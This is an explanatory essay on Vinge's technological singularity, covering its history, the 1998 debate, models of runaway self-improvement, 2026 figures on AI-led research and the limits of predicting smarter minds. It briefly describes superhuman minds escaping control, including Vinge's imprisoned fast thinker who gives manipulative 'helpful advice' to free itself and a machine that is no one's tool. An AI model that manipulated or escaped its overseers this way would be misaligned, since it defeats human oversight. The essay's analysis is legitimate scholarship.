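# Vinge's technological singularity and the place of humans beside superintelligence

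## Vinge's claim and where it came from

The technological singularity is the point at which the creation of minds more intelligent than any human makes existing models of the future fail. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, named the idea in the early 1980s and published its best-known statement in 1993. He argued that technology would produce such minds within a few decades, that progress would then escape human control, and that people could not foresee what came after. Vinge wrote of "superhuman intelligence". Later writers mostly say "superintelligence", which can mean the same thing, for a mind that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

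Vinge took his doctorate in mathematics in 1971 and taught at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000, when he retired to write full-time. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes him as a professor of mathematics, while San Diego State lists him as an emeritus professor of computer science. His first story appeared in 1965. Critics often credit his novella *True Names* (1981) with the first full picture of cyberspace, and three of his later science fiction novels won Hugo Awards. His fiction is part of the history of the singularity because he came to the idea partly through a problem in plotting stories.

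### From a panel remark to a NASA paper

In a 2001 *Locus* interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge said he first used the term in 1982, on a scientific panel. His idea, as he recalled it, was that a human-equivalent intelligence would very soon make everything different, and that the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He did not name the meeting, but it was probably AAAI-82, the 1982 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, because in 1998 he mentioned a remark from the audience there.

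Vinge's claim first appeared in print in a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The column predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". It added that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* lists no earlier printed use of "singularity" in this sense.

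Ten years later, on 30 and 31 March 1993, NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held a symposium in Westlake, Ohio. According to the foreword of NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted speculative, long-range ideas and chose four keynote speakers who had each done major work in two different fields, including Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Most later discussion goes back to the paper Vinge gave there, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He forecast that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*.

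Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, no one can prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he reasoned, so laws against such advances only ensure that someone else makes them first. He allowed that the singularity might never happen, for instance if the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right, or if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe. If it does happen, he thought people could still have some influence over the starting conditions. He compared this to setting off an avalanche, where a small push can matter a great deal but it may not be clear which push is the right one.

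### What von Neumann and Good had already said

Vinge traced the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann through an obituary, and did not present the idea as wholly his own. In that obituary, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

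The singularity sentence is weaker evidence of von Neumann's own wording than its fame suggests. It is a single sentence in Stanislaw Ulam's long obituary of him, where Ulam summarizes a conversation. Ulam puts the preceding sentence, a worry that humanity might lose interest in science, in quotation marks as von Neumann's own words, but he doesn't do the same for the singularity sentence. Vinge's remark that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity" claims a little more than the obituary supports, since the phrase could be Ulam's.

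Whoever coined it, the sentence describes accelerating technology in general and doesn't mention superhuman minds. Vinge noted this difference, since for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He took this idea from the biologist Gunther Stent, whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) predicted an end to progress. Vinge pointed out that Stent himself had named transhuman intelligence as one thing that would upset this prediction. In 1998 Vinge applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom. He agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that without superintelligence it would not bring a singularity, because tools and design problems would grow too complex and progress would level off.

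Vinge's idea was easy to confuse with von Neumann's. In a 1989 magazine story quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a speaker credits the singularity to Vinge but explains it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people, which is much closer to von Neumann's idea.

The other precursor, the British statistician I. J. Good, did put a superhuman mind at the centre. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, dated 1965 in Vinge's reference list) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. According to a note by Good, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper originated in talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963.

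In the passage that Vinge quoted, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than any person and could design a machine better than itself. Repeating this step would produce what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended.

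Vinge accepted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but objected to his proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. He thought Good had captured the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, chiefly that such a machine would not be anyone's tool.

### Four routes

Good imagined a machine. Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive, and he counted the variety as one more reason to be confident that it would:

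- Someone builds computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between person and computer becomes so intimate that the user reasonably counts as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast of 2005 to 2030 mainly on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. For the first route, he also assumed that if people can build a machine of human ability, they can build a more able one shortly afterwards. He treated this as close to obvious, but Max More, a writer on human enhancement, disagreed. He found human-level machines fairly plausible but superintelligence a much more remote prospect. Vinge replied that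 most people he met had the opposite view and found the human-level machine harder to accept.

Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification, which meant raising human ability instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was very likely the easier approach, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". It was also already under way, mostly without its developers noticing. In 1993 he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

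Vinge's research proposals ranged from modest to alarming. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He noted that a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to work through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might yield about a million bits a second, but only with a web of very precisely placed electrodes. He therefore wondered about giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains were still forming. He had hoped this work would prove the safer path, but he concluded only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options.

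### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge named two kinds of greater-than-human intelligence. One, weak superhumanity, is a mind of human quality that runs much faster. To show that even this would be formidable, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A week for the masters would then be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, enough time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. He added that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

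Strong superhumanity is a difference in quality, which Vinge illustrated with a dog's mind. It is hard to believe that such a mind, run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would produce any human insight, but the result might be different if the mind were cleverly rewired first. The example is a good argument against the idea that only speed matters. It is a weaker argument that there is a level as far above humans as humans are above dogs, and Vinge conceded that he could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. He came closest in the essay's last section, where he expected such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem.

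Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. Routes to superintelligence also differ in which kind they would produce. Uploading, or copying a human brain into a computer, would in its most conservative form produce only the weak kind, because the copy keeps the original's design however fast it runs.

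### The 1998 discussion

By 1998 the singularity had been widely discussed, but the economist Robin Hanson thought it had received very little scrutiny. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, among them Bostrom, More, the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on the dangers of AI. Good and Stent were invited but are not among the thirteen. Vinge answered each commentator, and from 6 to 20 September they all debated the idea on the Extropians email list, a forum for people hopeful about radical technology. *The Transhumanist Reader* republished comments by eight of the participants (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

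Vinge found that his replies contained conjectures that contradicted one another, so he put a short statement of his starting point at the top. In it he claimed that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would yield "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

This is much milder than the black hole comparison of 1983, because "less understandable" is a matter of degree. Vinge still felt drawn to the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. He also no longer treated rapid progress as essential to the singularity. In 1993 he had called superhumanity its essence on one page and the "intellectual runaway" its essence on another. Now he told Bostrom that a near-vertical rise in progress was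 just a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

A hard takeoff is a passage from human-level to far superhuman ability within hours to months, while a soft takeoff takes years to decades. In the email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge used both terms in a message of 16 September, without giving durations, and added a third possibility, that no singularity happens. He then ranked the outcomes, though he called the exercise foolish. His first was a very hard takeoff arising from finely distributed computer systems. His second was no singularity, because engineers never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle merging of people and machines into something like one organism. In his replies, Vinge said that he expected the transition to be extremely fast but hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever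 so much safer".

In an earlier message, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson had separated a modest thesis from a radical one. The modest thesis, which most thoughtful people would grant, was that superhuman machines may well appear if humanity's descendants keep improving their technology for a billion years, and that their world is hard to envision from here. He had read Vinge as making the radical one, that the machines would arrive within a few decades and the upheaval within a few years after that. The message of 16 September exasperated Hanson, and he gave up. He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and would neither elaborate on nor defend his opinions about dates and speed. The complaint is fair about speed, which the two points don't address, but it understates what else they claim. "Another few years" is a loose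 claim about timing, and the claim about understanding was the one the other commentators attacked most often.

Together, the essay and the replies make an argument in four steps. First, superhuman minds take over the work of invention and produce their successors ever faster, in a runaway. Second, humans cannot predict what follows, because those minds are more intelligent than any human forecaster. Third, Vinge tries to picture it anyway by comparing the position of people beside superhuman minds to that of animals beside people. Fourth, he draws his view of the role left to humans from that comparison. A reader can accept some of these steps without accepting them all. A soft takeoff would remove the runaway without making a strongly superhuman mind any easier to predict, and a mind that nobody could predict need not treat people as people treat animals.

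## How superhuman intelligence is supposed to speed up progress

Vinge based his argument for runaway progress on a comparison of three ways to test ideas. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variation on living creatures. In that case, he wrote, "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can imagine the result of an action and drop a bad idea without acting on it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. They could also create minds more intelligent than themselves, with each generation taking less time than the one before.

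Human thought certainly produces new designs much faster than natural selection does. Yudkowsky noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that a mutation that makes its carriers 3% fitter needs about 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. Thinking much faster than ours also seems physically possible. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky concluded that thinking could run at least a million times faster without exotic hardware, which is the speed-up Vinge had imagined for his prisoner in the house.

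Getting from fast thinking to fast progress is harder. Unlike natural selection, which tests an idea against the world, a person or a program tests it against a model of the world, and running a wrong model faster only repeats the mistake. Hal Finney, a programmer who defended Vinge in the 1998 email debate, gave a partial answer when he argued that computer simulations could be not only faster but also larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a person can imagine. He pointed to the chess machine Deep Blue, which could examine billions of positions. But chess is an unusually favorable example because its rules are a perfect model of the game.

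### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky turned the argument into a sum in 1996, when he was seventeen. His illustration, which the blogger Papworth quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), starts from computing speed that doubles every two years. People do the research behind each doubling, so what it really takes is two years of work. Now suppose that AIs of human ability take over the research and run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling still takes two years. After it the AIs think twice as fast and fit two years of work into one calendar year, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is

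2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

The sum stays finite because each step takes half the remaining time. After two years, two remain; after three years, one remains, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, meaning that a quantity grows without limit before a definite date.

Papworth placed the passage next to a joke about Elvis impersonators, who had supposedly increased from 170 to 85,000 and would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. Yudkowsky later became somewhat suspicious of his own sum too. In 2013 he repeated it with a first doubling of 18 months, which gave a total of 36 months, and called it just as naive as the view he was using it to attack.

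Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known popular writer on the singularity, held that view. His graph of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power as chips improve, continued at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why minds like that would still need 18 months to produce the next chip. His calculation is a good reply to Kurzweil because it shows that we can't assume the pace of research will stay the same when the researchers are replaced. Yudkowsky did not offer it as a forecast. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much, since an AI would sooner improve its algorithms or spread onto existing computers than wait for a new chip factory.

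The sum also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each doubling takes f times as much work as the last. The researchers are twice as fast but have f times as much to do, so each step takes f/2 times as long as the step before, and step k, counting from zero, takes 2(f/2)^k years. As long as f is below 2, the steps shrink and the total is

2 / (1 − f/2) = 4 / (2 − f) years.

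This gives the original 4 years when f = 1, 8 years when f = 1.5, and 40 years when f = 1.9. When f = 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years, as it did when people did the work. When f is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

| Work needed per doubling (f) | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
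| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | no limit before year 4 |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 years | no limit before year 8 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | steady doubling |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years | ever slower growth |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain. Progress never stops, even with f = 3, but a gain that takes seven and a half years in the second row takes more than two centuries in the last.

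### The growth equation

The same idea can run smoothly instead of in steps. Let A stand for the ability of the researchers, and let it grow according to

dA/dt = cA^(1+e).

Here c sets the basic pace and e (not the mathematical constant) sets how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by A gives a proportional growth rate of cA^e, so every doubling of ability multiplies the growth rate by 2^e. If e is zero, the growth rate stays at c and ability grows exponentially. If e is negative, the growth rate falls as ability rises; with e = −1, for example, ability grows linearly.

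For e above zero the equation has a blow-up date. To find it, move everything involving A to one side, which gives A^(−1−e) dA = c dt, and integrate from a starting ability A0 at time zero:

(A0^(−e) − A^(−e)) / e = ct.

As A grows without limit, A^(−e) shrinks to nothing. What remains is A0^(−e) / e = ct, so the date is

t = 1 / (c e A0^e).

A faster basic pace or a more able starting point always brings it closer. A stronger feedback does too, unless A0 is very small.

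The two versions correspond when e = 1 − log2(f), because doubling the speed while multiplying the work by f changes the pace of doublings by a factor of 2/f, which is 2^e in the equation. Yudkowsky's original calculation has f = 1, so e = 1, while steady doubling has f = 2, so e = 0. With his numbers, the smooth version reaches infinite speed after about 2.9 years instead of 4, because the researchers benefit from each small gain immediately instead of waiting for a whole doubling. An equation for world population published in 1960 belongs to the same family.

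Vinge said in 1998 that he never meant anything would become infinite, and physics wouldn't allow it anyway. The blow-up date is best read as a date by which the equation must have stopped being true. The argument over the runaway is about what happens before then, mostly about whether e is above zero and for how long.

### Do the easy gains come first?

Hanson thought the case for a runaway increase in intelligence depended on the idea that an engineer that made itself 1% smarter would find the next 1% no harder. He expected the easiest improvements to come first. Students learn how to learn, for instance, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly.

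He had two larger examples. The first was the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach. Smarter people should then have found even better ways, but the rise did not accelerate. The second was that for decades computers made chip engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because chips became harder to design. If better tools really did make the engineers that much more capable, f is close to 2.

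Yudkowsky replied that people have never been able to reinvest their gains in their own brains. Schooling gave no one faster neurons or a larger cortex, so the Flynn effect doesn't test what would happen if they could. Chip engineers had the same limitation. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much Intel's progress would slow if its engineers could use only computers from 1998. He admitted that he couldn't answer, but he thought it would be badly wrong to predict that yearly progress would fall to its 1998 level. Faster computers are only part of what makes an engineer productive, so doubling their speed falls far short of doubling the engineer's output. This is a good explanation of why Moore's law did not accelerate, but it also means that the history of computing can't show that it would accelerate if machines did the engineering.

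Yudkowsky observed that Intel had put exponentially more money and researcher-hours into successive generations of chips, but computing power had doubled in less time than the investment did. Each doubling therefore needed less than twice the investment of the one before, which would put f below 2, on the explosive side. Hanson's point about tools raises the estimate, because later engineers also had better software, so investment alone undercounts their effort. Money is also a poor stand-in for speed. Intel had not hired twice as many researchers to get each new chip in half the time, presumably because some discoveries have to wait for others.

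Other fields seem to offer less support for runaway progress. Yudkowsky suspected that in much of science, exponentially growing investment was producing a roughly constant amount of progress each year. He cited the economist Tyler Cowen's finding that one measure of American productivity growth fell from 0.75% a year before the 1970s to 0.25% afterwards. He sensibly concluded that no single law of returns covers every case.

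Yudkowsky's most favourable evidence came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to evolve. Human brains are also about four times the size of chimpanzees' but appear to bring much more than four times the practical benefit. The obvious objection is that most of this benefit came from language, which lets people accumulate knowledge, and that a species can cross that threshold only once. Yudkowsky answered that humans may be only slightly past it, since they can't copy skills from one head to another as machines might. He conceded that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim of this kind.

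Hanson's most precise criticism was economic. He argued that faster thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper once, which raises output once but doesn't imply faster growth afterwards. In the equation, his claim is that e is zero, so doubling A doubles output but leaves the growth rate unchanged. He accepted that growth rates seem to rise with the size of the world economy, which would make e positive, but he argued that this had been happening for thousands of years and gave no reason to expect more than the historical trend.

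On the email list he added two facts that fit badly with a direct link between progress and processor speed. Progress accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, although brains ran no faster. Computers then became vastly faster during the twentieth century, but progress hardly accelerated. Finney answered that the world still had too little computing power to make a difference. He argued that if machines gained problem-solving methods as good as people's, they would do most of the world's thinking within a few decades. Hanson granted the premise and calculated that output might then double every two years. That would be extraordinary by past standards, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough to be what Vinge meant.

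Vinge can answer the point about a one-off jump, because his mechanism is a series of jumps in which each new mind makes the next. Hanson's objection still matters, since a series of jumps produces a runaway only if the intervals between them shrink. That depends on f, which neither man had measured.

### Experiments, money and institutions

More had doubts about superintelligence, but he expected faster versions of a human-level machine to follow easily. He argued that such a mind would still have to set up experiments and wait for the results, and would have only a human's imagination. He pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't made anything smarter than themselves. One fast machine might think more quickly than one person, but a community of people could keep up by dividing the work.

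The last of these points is the weakest. Adding people speeds up a project only when they can work in parallel, and much research has to be done in sequence. Yudkowsky noted that, in computing, one fast processor can generally do the work of many slow ones, but the reverse isn't always true. He expected researchers with larger or better-designed brains to be even more valuable. A machine could also try changes to its own design, which no cognitive scientist can do.

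More was more convincing about the world outside the laboratory. Even a true superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of companies, governments and other machines, most of which would work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains showed up in their productivity. He therefore expected a "surge" instead of a singularity, with progress faster than anyone is used to but still continuous. Similarly, when Finney suggested that new ideas might leave laboratories faster than society could absorb them, Hanson replied that economic growth has worked that way for a long time.

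Vinge answered More's point about speed by referring him back to the simulation argument, which doesn't deal with experiments or institutions. Yudkowsky later replied more fully and conceded a good deal. He granted that particle physicists wait for accelerators and astronomers wait for telescopes, so thinking twice as fast would mainly make astronomers more frustrated. Mathematicians, however, need little except thought. Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, whereas nobody would leave a large telescope idle. Yudkowsky inferred from this that thinking is the scarce resource in most fields. Where equipment is the bottleneck, investment would move into better equipment, although building it would take time.

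He compared that delay with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained its own growth. But about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared late, because they came from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, and this limited the growth to one doubling every two minutes. If all the neutrons had appeared immediately, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Slow experiments could similarly hold back self-improving machines. Their growth would still be self-sustaining, but people would have time to notice and react, which is close to what More predicted.

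Yudkowsky hoped an AI could get around the bottleneck by working out the structure of proteins through thought alone. It might then order custom proteins from a commercial laboratory and soon have molecular factories of its own. The first step has largely happened. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the structures of many single proteins with great accuracy. No molecular factories have followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was imagining a far more capable mind using the predictions, but predicting the structures was clearly not the only obstacle.

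He also considered an AI that already used a large share of the world's computers when it first reached human ability. Such a system would be hard to speed up without new chips. He guessed that a program needing so much hardware would have poor algorithms and would therefore gain more from better ones, but he said he was unsure.

### Resistance and Murphy's Counterpoint

Benford, a physicist and novelist, objected that a simple resistive term removes the singularity from any equation. He said the real world always has such resistance, because power fails, parts break and the people left behind may interfere.

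Benford's resistance rules out a blow-up only if it rises faster than growth does as ability increases. Suppose that ability A grows at a rate of cA^2 and that the resistance is bA. Once A is larger than b/c, growth exceeds the resistance and the blow-up still happens. If the resistance is bA^3 instead, ability levels off at c/b. Vinge was curious how such a term would show itself, and thought that some apparently fixed barriers might turn out to be misconceptions. He doubted that the new minds would depend on everybody else for long, because they would soon have their own infrastructure. Benford's argument does rule out an infinite result, which Vinge hadn't claimed, but it leaves open whether ability would level off near the human level or far above it.

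Vinge himself proposed a more specific kind of resistance. In 1993 he had described a future in which computers stop improving because people can't automate the complicated work of designing them. In 1998 he summed up a related problem in a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It states that the most software can achieve rises only as the logarithm of hardware power, so every tenfold gain in hardware adds the same fixed amount. Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 using it to explain why the singularity was obviously never going to happen. He stressed that he wasn't claiming the law was true and hadn't said how to measure what software achieves.

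Computer chess looks like a real example of diminishing returns. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy follows the playing strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. Their Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. But whether this shows diminishing returns depends heavily on how ability is measured. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of beating the same opponent by about 1.8. A straight line in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning.

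In chess, too, better software more than made up for weaker hardware. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, rated about 2,700, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached a rating of 3,202 while doing about a fifth as many calculations a second.

Even if Murphy's Counterpoint were true, it would not necessarily stop progress. Yudkowsky described a case with fixed hardware, in which an AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gets back log(w), then log(w + log(w)), and the sequence soon settles at a fixed value. But if software does the research to improve hardware, and each doubling of hardware still takes a fixed amount of research, as in the original calculation, the logarithm of hardware power grows at a rate proportional to itself. What software can achieve then grows exponentially, without stopping or becoming infinite at a finite date. Progress stalls only if hardware also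 becomes harder to improve, which is the situation Vinge described in 1993.

Vinge suggested judging which future was coming by how programmers built large systems. If they kept using traditional, fully specified engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology, and the most powerful systems became easier to describe as animals than as machines, he would bet on the singularity. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so by this test the singularity looks like the better bet. The change of method doesn't show that the returns grow faster than logarithmically.

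### What companies measured in 2026

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, according to companies that measured their own systems. Anthropic (2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four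 to eight hours still needed human intervention.

A share of the work can't be read directly as a gain in speed. If the 26% took no time at all and the other 74% took as long as before, with each part starting only after the previous one finished, the whole would go about 1.35 times faster. Doubling the speed would require a share of at least half. The real speedup could be lower, because people have to check what the AI has done, or higher, because an AI can also run experiments that people wouldn't have had time for.

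*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a stricter test than automation, which it calls "self-sustaining acceleration". This is a state in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation of the research does not guarantee this, although some writers have assumed it would. In the doubling sum with f = 3, machines do all the work, but each improvement still takes longer than the last. Whether acceleration is self-sustaining depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. One of these is the exponent e, the percentage rise in the growth rate for each 1% rise in ability.

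*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) frames the problem much as Yudkowsky did with his reactor analogy. It defines a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, which corresponds to f below 2 and e above zero, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. AI systems can cross this threshold at any level of capability, and before anyone sees progress accelerate. Rapid progress can also come entirely from other sources, such as larger budgets, so on its own it is weak evidence that the number is above 1.

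To estimate f, a company would have to record how much research effort, by people and machines together, went into each of several equal improvements. To estimate e, it would compare the rate of improvement before and after a known rise in the AI's research ability, with staff and computing power held steady or corrected for. Anthropic's figures give a rough indication of such a rise, since the AI's role clearly grew between February and August, but neither they nor OpenAI's milestone measures the rate of progress. The choice of scale is also a problem, as it was in chess, because growth that is exponential on one measure of ability is a straight line on another, and switching from the first to the second changes e from zero to −1.

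The other difficulty is that the first few years would reveal little about the long-term outcome. If f is 1.9, the first three doublings in Yudkowsky's sum take 5.7 years in total, and if f is 2.1, they take 6.3 years. A company would struggle to tell these apart in its own records, yet in the first case progress accelerates without limit as year 40 approaches, while in the second each doubling takes longer than the last.

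## Why a smarter mind's choices cannot be predicted exactly

Vinge encountered the limit on prediction as a young writer, long before he had a theory of runaway progress. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he set out to write a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In an introduction that Barnes & Noble's *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* reproduces, he recalls planning a prelude about experiments on chimpanzees. His younger sister thought the plot sounded dull except for the chimpanzee, so he wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and put off "the important story" about the human hero. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog* magazine, bought "Bookworm, Run!" and published it in March 1966.

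Norman, the chimpanzee, can draw on every file the United States government holds, but readers can easily follow him. He packs Bermuda shorts and a typewriter for his escape, steals a light aircraft and crashes it by climbing too steeply, although the correct procedure is in his memory. The amplified chimpanzee was no cleverer than his author, but an amplified human would be.

Vinge never wrote the sequel, but he once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recounted this in his 1987 collection *True Names... and Other Dangers*, and *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, quotes the passage. He had extended a technology in a straightforward way and found that he couldn't say what came next. He concluded that writers face this problem whenever they imagine minds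 greater than their own, and that people would face it in reality when somebody created such a mind.

A novelist can partly get around this problem. To make a character seem cleverer than herself, she can invent the puzzle after its solution, or spend a month on a decision that the character makes in a second. A forecaster can't rearrange the world to fit a guess. Vinge avoided the problem by setting novels in a galaxy where superhuman intelligence is impossible in some regions, which he admitted was a "magical assumption". He also admired Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which follows its characters into the singularity. According to Vinge, Stross said that by the time the story reached the 2070s, he was no longer seriously claiming that things would be like that.

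### How much Vinge claimed

Vinge stated the limit in a strong form and a mild one. In *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview, Kelly (1995) asked him what a singularity would mean for a culture, and Vinge answered that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". By 1998 he claimed only that progress would be less understandable than in the past.

Vinge seems to have believed the strong form of the claim even when he defended the mild one, so his milder statements don't simply show that he grew more cautious with age. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) repeated the mild form to a computing conference, saying that what follows is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances. But at 63 he told the magazine Reason that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

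Defending the mild form only requires explaining why superior minds would make forecasting harder than earlier inventions did. The strong form is much easier to refute, because a single useful forecast that still held after the singularity would disprove it.

"Unknowable" is also ambiguous. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, took it to mean "unpredictable". In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, an interview from around the time of his last novel, Vinge used a stronger word, "unintelligible". He said that earlier inventions had consequences that nobody expected but that people could understand afterwards. In his example, Mark Twain, if brought here by time machine, would understand the twenty-first century in a day or two, but a goldfish never would. Twain could hardly have predicted this century in any detail, so a future can be unpredictable without being unintelligible.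 The argument that later writers built on Campbell's remark concerns only prediction. A chess player who fails to foresee a move may understand it fully once a stronger player explains it.

In the same interview, Vinge also conceded that although the future would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me", people who had amplified their own intelligence could follow it. A friend in robotics had told him that the future would make sense to anyone riding the curve of increasing intelligence, and that he intended to ride it. The prediction horizon, the date beyond which an observer can no longer forecast usefully, therefore depends on the observer as well as on the future.

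### The argument from chess

The usual version of the argument compares two chess players, one stronger than the other:

1. Suppose the weaker player could predict exactly what the stronger one would do in any position.
2. In her own games, she could ask what the stronger player would do in her place and make that move.
3. She would then play just as the stronger player does, and her results would be just as good.
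4. But she is weaker, so some of her predictions must be wrong.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presented the same reasoning about superintelligence as a proof by contradiction. He argued that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is, which the definition of superintelligence rules out. He added that this holds even if we know the system's final goals.

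Someone who can make all the same decisions as a chess player must be as smart as that player at chess, because the skill consists entirely of choosing moves. In other fields, this inference holds only if the predicted decisions include every detail. Anyone can predict that a superintelligent engineer will design a better chip, but predicting its exact layout would require designing the chip oneself.

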